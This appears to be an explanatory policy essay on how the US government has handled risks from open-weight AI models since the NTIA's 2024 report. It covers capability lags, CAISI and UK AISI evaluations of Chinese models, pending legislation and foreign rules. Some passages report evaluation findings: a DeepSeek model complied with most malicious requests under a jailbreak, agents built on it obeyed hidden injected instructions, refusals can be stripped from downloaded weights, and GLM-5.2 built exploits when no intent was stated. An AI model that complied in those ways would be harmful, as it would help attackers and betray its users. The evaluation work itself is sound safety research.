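An appendix shows how an agency might handle one risk, that AI lets more people make a weapon. Experts would test the leading open and closed models to find out how much training a person still needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and where that person could get the materials. The agency would then look up the answers in a grid:

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
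|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | A, B or C | A, B or C | A, B or C | B or C |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | A, B or C | A, B or C | A or B | B |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | A, B or C | A, B or C | A or B | No action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | A | A | No action | No action |

Option A is to restrict certain classes of models, including both open weights and access to closed models. Option B is to restrict materials, and option C is to control how customers fine-tune closed models on sensitive data. If someone with a master's degree could make the weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the agency should consider A or B.

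The NTIA offered this grid as an example of the method, not as recommended thresholds. From the New World liked the grid because it reflects the fact that building a weapon is often harder than knowing how to build one, but doubted that restricting information would always be better than changing the supply of materials.

The grid has an advantage over the NTIA's definition of marginal risk. Its levels do not rise when someone publishes a more dangerous model, so it still captures risk that builds up through a series of small increases. But it measures what a person can do with any kind of AI, not what open weights add, and it leaves out benefits, which the NTIA told the government to consider in the main text.

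The same template can be filled in for a different risk, with invented thresholds:

| Part of the template | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Unskilled criminals break into hospital equipment by exploiting flaws whose fixes are public but not yet installed |
| Indicator of skill | Who can turn a published fix into a working attack with a model's help: a specialist, a programmer, a hobbyist or anyone |
| Indicator of exposure | How long hospitals usually take to install a fix: a day, a month or a year |
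| Threshold | A hobbyist can build the attack, and hospitals take more than a month |
| Possible responses | Restrict models with this ability, pay for faster updates, or disconnect old equipment |

The template omits how long each response would take, which may determine which responses can help, since nobody can undo a release. Suppose testers find that hobbyists succeed with the best closed model and that hospitals take a year to install fixes, which puts both indicators past the threshold. If an open-weight model will catch up in eight months, but faster updates would take twelve months to arrange and disconnecting old equipment would take eighteen, only a restriction can take effect in time.

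### Can monitoring work when nobody can undo a release?

The NTIA admitted that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future releases. It added that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arise only after someone had developed or released the dangerous models.

Critics took this as a reason to act sooner. In Techopedia's *White House Says No Limits Needed for Open Source AI*, Richard Bird of the security company Traceable AI summed up the advice as "wait and see" and called it bad governance to make policy after bad things happen. His demands concerned bias and privacy more than weapons, but the objection is more serious for weapons, because a government cannot learn from a first mistake that kills many people. Transformer reported that in the same week the law professor Lawrence Lessig argued that the risk of misuse from highly capable open models would at some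 point be "clearly too great".

Venzke (2024), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, replied in *NTIA's Balanced Approach* that the plan was more than "wait and see", because the government was to hire people, gather evidence and prepare responses. Venzke called the plan an exercise in realism and humility, since nobody yet knew which harms were unique to open models or which rules would prevent them. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, agreed that many arguments for restrictions lacked concrete evidence, and MeriTalk quoted similar praise from CDT and Mozilla. All three groups had argued for openness during the inquiry, so their approval was to be expected.

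The best defence of monitoring is that the government can test closed models and act before an open one catches up. For this to work, the lag has to be long enough:

capability lag > time to detect the danger + time to decide + time for a rule to take effect

Suppose detection takes three months and a rule needs another three to take effect. The NTIA's inquiry took nine months from the executive order to the report, and it produced only advice. If a decision takes as long, the government needs 15 months in total. It would have three months to spare under the Center for AI Policy's estimate of the lag, but would be seven months late under Stability AI's.

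The government could save time by agreeing on thresholds and legal powers in advance. If that cut the time needed for a decision to one month, the total would fall to seven months, just under Stability AI's eight months. The plan therefore depended on preparation that the NTIA recommended but could not carry out itself. With lags of about three to seven months, as in late 2026, even a well-prepared government would be too slow in most cases unless it also tested closed models before their release.

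Open models may sometimes not lag behind closed ones. A week before the report appeared, Meta released Llama 3.1, which it called the first open model at the frontier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that it reportedly performed about as well as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. GPT-4 was more than a year old, but Anthropic had released the first Claude 3.5 model only the month before. If an open model is the first to gain a dangerous ability, nobody will have had the chance to see that ability in a closed model beforehand.

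People who study only closed models can also miss dangers that come from altering the weights. The think tank CNAS (2024) had pointed out in April that people may use new techniques and tools to unlock worrying abilities after a model's release. A well-guarded closed model, for example, would hardly have revealed the harm from the adapters that make sexual images of particular people.

The NTIA's main argument against immediately restricting weights was that doing so would cut off the evidence needed to judge the risks. Researchers do learn a great deal from published weights, but the resulting evidence is lopsided because benefits are easier to observe than private misuse. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn more generally that policy based only on existing evidence neglects harms that are hard to measure or have never happened before.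 They note that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

They want the first rules to make companies produce and share evidence, not to restrict models before the risks have been studied. This is close to the NTIA's first step, but they favour compulsion because they think it self-defeating to postpone transparency rules for lack of evidence. Alan Davidson, who led the NTIA, told Axios (2024) that the government could not yet measure the marginal risk of open models precisely, so the agency had chosen to "monitor, but not mandate". He accepted that requirements might become necessary later. But difficulty in measuring a risk is a reason to require better measurements, at least from the few developers whose models might be dangerous.

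A requirement to test can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose a test delays a release by three months, which costs the public $50 million in lost benefits. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model would make possible an attack causing $100 billion of damage that no existing model could have helped with, and the test has a 60 percent chance of discovering this in time. The expected saving is:

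0.001 × 0.6 × $100 billion = $60 million

The test is worth the delay, although the model is almost certainly harmless. If the chance of such an attack were 1 in 100,000, the saving would be only $0.6 million, and the government should let the developer publish without waiting. These figures are invented, and nobody had reliable ones in 2024, but the calculation shows why a lack of proof does not by itself favour publication. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) reaches a similar position without numbers, calling for thorough testing and independent evaluation before the release of any model suspected of being able to create weapons of mass destruction.

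Defenders of the NTIA can reply that a rule made under such uncertainty might restrict the wrong models and be hard to repeal. It might also achieve little. Martin Casado, an investor, and Ion Stoica, a computer scientist, argued that restricting open models would not hamper China, because China would steal closed ones. Their argument applies better to rival states than to criminals, few of whom could steal a leading developer's weights.

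The NTIA's advice against restrictions was reasonable for the models of July 2024, which even MIRI thought probably posed no catastrophic risk. The NTIA was less justified in asking that the risks of future models "substantially" outweigh the benefits before the government restricts them. If wrongly allowing a release is permanent and wrongly restricting one is not, the government should arguably act when the risks and benefits are about equal, or even earlier.

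A reader commenting on From the New World's article supported the advice but cared most about whether the government would preserve the option to restrict weights later. The NTIA set no dates for the work needed to preserve that option, and it left the agency responsible for each risk to set the thresholds.

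## Which of the NTIA's recommendations have been carried out?

The US government has followed the NTIA's most immediate advice, since no federal rule generally stops a developer from publishing a model's weights. It has also collected a good deal of evidence, but it has done much less to set thresholds and very little to make sure it could act in time. Most of this happened under a new administration with its own aims, so the NTIA may deserve little credit where later policy matches its advice.

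### A new president and a new plan

The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists Executive Order 14110 among 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda that President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Trump also told two advisers to review everything that agencies had done under those orders. The NTIA's report was only advice, so there was no rule to repeal. But revoking Executive Order 14110 removed its definition of a dual-use foundation model and its requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Those reports would have given the government some of the evidence the NTIA wanted.

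Two other pieces of Biden-era work had begun to add detail to the plan. NIST published a first draft of AI 800-1, its guidance on misuse of dual-use foundation models, in the same week as the NTIA's report. The draft advises developers to anticipate misuse, measure the risk, manage it before releasing a model, and respond to reports of misuse afterwards. A second draft, in January 2025, put more emphasis on marginal risk and added advice for developers of open models. The guidance is voluntary, and its advice on responding to misuse is the hardest part to follow for a developer that cannot see who uses its model or correct the copies.

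The other was an export rule, also issued in January 2025, that would have required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. It exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, favours openness more firmly than the NTIA did in 2024, when it advised the government to watch for risks from open models. The plan leaves the choice between an open and a closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" and promises a supportive environment for open models, including cheaper access to computing power for start-ups and academics. It also gives the NTIA the new job of bringing companies and others together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.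 The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* points out that the NTIA had run the public inquiry.

The plan assigned risk monitoring to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI was to test leading models for national security risks, assess Chinese models and how widely they are used, and recruit researchers. The plan's reasoning was that rival countries will probably soon have models that pose the same dangers as American frontier models. The NTIA had made much the same argument for testing closed models.

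### What CAISI has measured

CAISI's published tests are the clearest case of a recommendation that the government has put into practice. Five of them cover these Chinese open-weight models:

| Published | Model | Tests of ability | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 13 of the evaluation's 19 benchmarks | Best US model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks |
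| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Eight benchmarks in four fields | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the US frontier |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks in four fields | Level with a US model released six months earlier |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with the UK's AISI | One exploit benchmark and one simulated network | Ahead of GLM-5.2, far behind the best closed models |

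To combine different benchmarks into one score, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task that best fit all the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored that model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

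This evaluation also shows why a government should test models itself. In DeepSeek's published results, V4 Pro matched closed models about two months old, while CAISI found that it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before it saw any results, and two of them were not public. On one of those two, in which a model rewrites programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On the public mathematics tests, the two models scored within a few points of each other. A government that relied on DeepSeek's figures would have underestimated its warning time by about six months.

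The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek is harder to use as evidence about the marginal risk of publishing weights. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. The Secretary of Commerce presented these results as proof that "American AI dominates". They can help a company choose a model for its own products, but they reveal little about marginal risk, because someone who has downloaded an American model can remove its refusals too. Poor security is not a general feature of open-weight models either. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open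 AI Models* points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hidden instructions at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the same evaluation.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on servers it controlled, so it did not need Z.ai's permission. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that required it to build an exploit and stated no bad intention. CAISI did not test an altered copy of the model, although OpenAI had done so for gpt-oss, and it acknowledges that its findings on safeguards are a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

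Information about who uses the models is even scarcer. CAISI counts downloads, and its 2025 evaluation (CAISI, 2025) found that in its first month Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many on Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had in the same period. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company may serve a single copy to millions of customers. After a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. People can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without naming the original.

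Evidence-gathering also remains mostly voluntary. The NTIA wanted the government to require audits and disclosures where appropriate, but no federal law does so. CAISI can test a published model without its developer's help, but the results come too late to affect that release.

### Measurements without thresholds

The NTIA said the lag between leading closed models and open-weight models gives policymakers time to prepare. Officials now have a much better idea of how long that lag is than in 2024, when the NTIA had only commenters' guesses. Britain's AISI puts the lag in cyber skills at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

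But the NTIA also wanted a threshold for each risk and a list of possible responses for when a risk reached its threshold. The closest match is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which the White House issued on 2 June 2026. It gives several departments 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

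Developers may ask the government whether a model they are building meets the threshold. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing, publishing or distributing a model.

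The order does not mention open weights. It covers only one of the dangers that concerned the NTIA and sets no equivalent threshold for biological weapons. The test is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether officials set the threshold sensibly, although publishing every detail would help attackers and let developers train their models for the test.

The order does more to carry out the NTIA's other advice, which was to strengthen defences instead of relying on restrictions. It creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The 2025 Action Plan had similarly proposed that every institution with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The benefit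 of these measures will depend on funding and speed, and the order adds no new money.

### Kimi K3 and the August exemption

Kimi K3 tested these arrangements within weeks. Moonshot AI launched the model as an online service on 16 July 2026. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. The company still planned to publish the full weights by 27 July, which would let others host the model.

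CAISI and its British counterpart tested K3 in the interval and published their results on 23 July, four days before the deadline. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on exploits for real browser flaws | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
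| Flaws exploited to the point of running any code on the target | No figure | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | No figure | 1 in 10 | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

K3 was therefore clearly more capable than the models attackers could already download, though much less capable than the best closed models. Its one complete attack indicates that it can break into a small, weakly defended company network if someone directs it and gives it a way in.

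The measurements are rough. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their cyber tests, and they based their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability on the browser benchmark alone. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, dated two weeks earlier, had given that model 21.4 percent on the same benchmark, so differences between test runs may matter when the lead is only eight points.

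This test comes closest of all the government's tests to the pre-release testing the NTIA had in mind, because it took place before Moonshot published the weights. But the two institutes had no agreed limit to compare the results with and no power to delay a Chinese release. TechInformed reports that Moonshot published the weights under its own licence.

Officials in Washington responded mainly to how Moonshot had made the model. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused the company of illegally acquiring Nvidia's most advanced chips and of training K3 on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. According to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, some officials considered restricting open-weight models, which drew objections from across the industry. The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness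 in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation, but that is far from proof.

Even if both accusations are true, they are a poor basis for a policy on published weights, because whether a model was trained lawfully or on smuggled chips does not determine whether it is dangerous. Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests.

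However, the administration then reportedly told developers, in a closed meeting at the White House on 4 August, that the voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models. All three main accounts rely on unnamed people. Reuters' report, carried by the Business Times as *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, cites two sources for the exemption. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three. Some of these may be the same people, so the number of separate witnesses is uncertain.

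The White House had not published the testing framework, and it might stay private, according to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times. Bloomberg emphasizes that the exemption spares Chinese models, while Reuters applies it to open models generally and gives Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama as examples. The reports agree on the main point and are probably right, but nobody outside the meeting can check the exact terms.

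Some practical arguments support such an exemption. Chinese companies have little reason to hand unreleased models to the US government, and CAISI can download the weights once they are released. Open-weight models are also usually weaker than the closed ones that officials have already seen. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours of adoption.

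The exemption still conflicts with the NTIA's advice on testing before release. Including open-weight models would have imposed little burden, since the scheme is voluntary. An American developer such as Nvidia or Meta might well have agreed to take part, even if Moonshot had refused.

Z.ai itself chose to delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, a delay Axios reported ten days after the meeting. CAISI later tested that model too, so the government still collected evidence about open-weight models despite the exemption. But the exemption left out testing at the stage when the results could have influenced a release.

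On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on a law to make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. They feared that opaque, case-by-case restrictions on American systems would make Chinese ones look cheaper and more predictable. The exemption adds to that problem, because a customer who wants to avoid delays from government review can choose an open-weight model.

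### Can the government act?

No one has set a threshold, but the House committees describe an event that might have crossed one. In late September and early October 2026, intruders broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Citing public reports, the committees say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The case is more serious than the failed agent attacks that Unit 42 uncovered, but it does not establish marginal risk, because a closed model might have worked equally well. Under the NTIA's plan, officials would already have listed possible responses to such an attack, but no public federal document does so for open-weight models.

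The committees' recommendations concern the use of Chinese models, not the publication of weights. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes proposals to ban Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. The Department of Homeland Security has already excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian systems.

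The committees compare these models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. The comparison is reasonable when the concern is dependence on a foreign supplier or hidden flaws in a model that runs inside a power company. It does not apply to misuse, because criminals can keep using the same weights whatever the government buys.

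Congress had not passed any law on frontier models by early December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals that month:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

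Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The NTIA had suggested that Congress might provide these powers. Requiring approval before release could keep a model's weights private, whereas an order issued after release could reach only companies that host the model. An American approval process could not stop a company in Beijing from posting its weights, but it might keep American cloud companies from offering them.

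Another problem is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, they would match today's closed models at hacking about a year before the measures began.

Leading American developers want protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate on security and on stopping rivals from copying their models. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes that developers claiming this protection should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute argues that businesses choose Chinese models partly because American releases are irregular. It also notes that 81 percent of larger Chinese open releases have very permissive licences, compared with 29 percent of American ones.

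The independent evaluation is the best part of the proposal, because it would come before publication and a failed test would have a consequence. But the schedule would put pressure on the evaluators. If a company's legal protection depended on regular releases, both the company and its supporters in government would want each model to pass. The institute admits that few models would be strong enough to beat Chinese rivals, safe enough to publish and harmless to the developers' own business. Even fewer may meet all three conditions if the best Chinese models keep getting better at hacking, though an American model could compete on price or language skills without matching their hacking ability.

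### Rules in Europe, California and China

The EU's AI Act partly exempts open models. A developer does not have to prepare the technical documents that the Act requires of others if it publishes a general-purpose model's weights, along with information about the model's design and use, under a free and open licence. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A licence that requires large commercial users to make a separate agreement, as Kimi K3's does, probably does not qualify.

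The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, test the model against attack and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights. A common estimate of training operations is:

operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × tokens in training

Training a model that uses all of its 400 billion weights for each token takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations on 15 trillion tokens, which is over the limit. But many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Training a model that uses 40 billion of its trillion weights at a time takes only about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations on 30 trillion tokens, which is under the limit, although this may well be the more capable model. The European Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk,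 but only if someone notices it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not forbid the publication of weights, but it does not exempt open-weight models either. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and, when they release a new model, explain how they assessed its catastrophic risk. These requirements are close to the compulsory disclosure that the NTIA had considered, but the revenue threshold could exclude important open-weight developers. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. Even if that doubled in 2026, as it has every year since 2022, Z.ai would not be subject to the requirements for large developers.

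China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third version, is guidance, not law. The 2025 version warned that flaws in an open model can spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals can adapt such models for their own purposes. Binding restrictions may come from elsewhere in the Chinese government. The Ministry of Commerce has proposed an export ban on certain hacking tools, and the House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, such limits would affect what people can download far more than any rule the NTIA considered.
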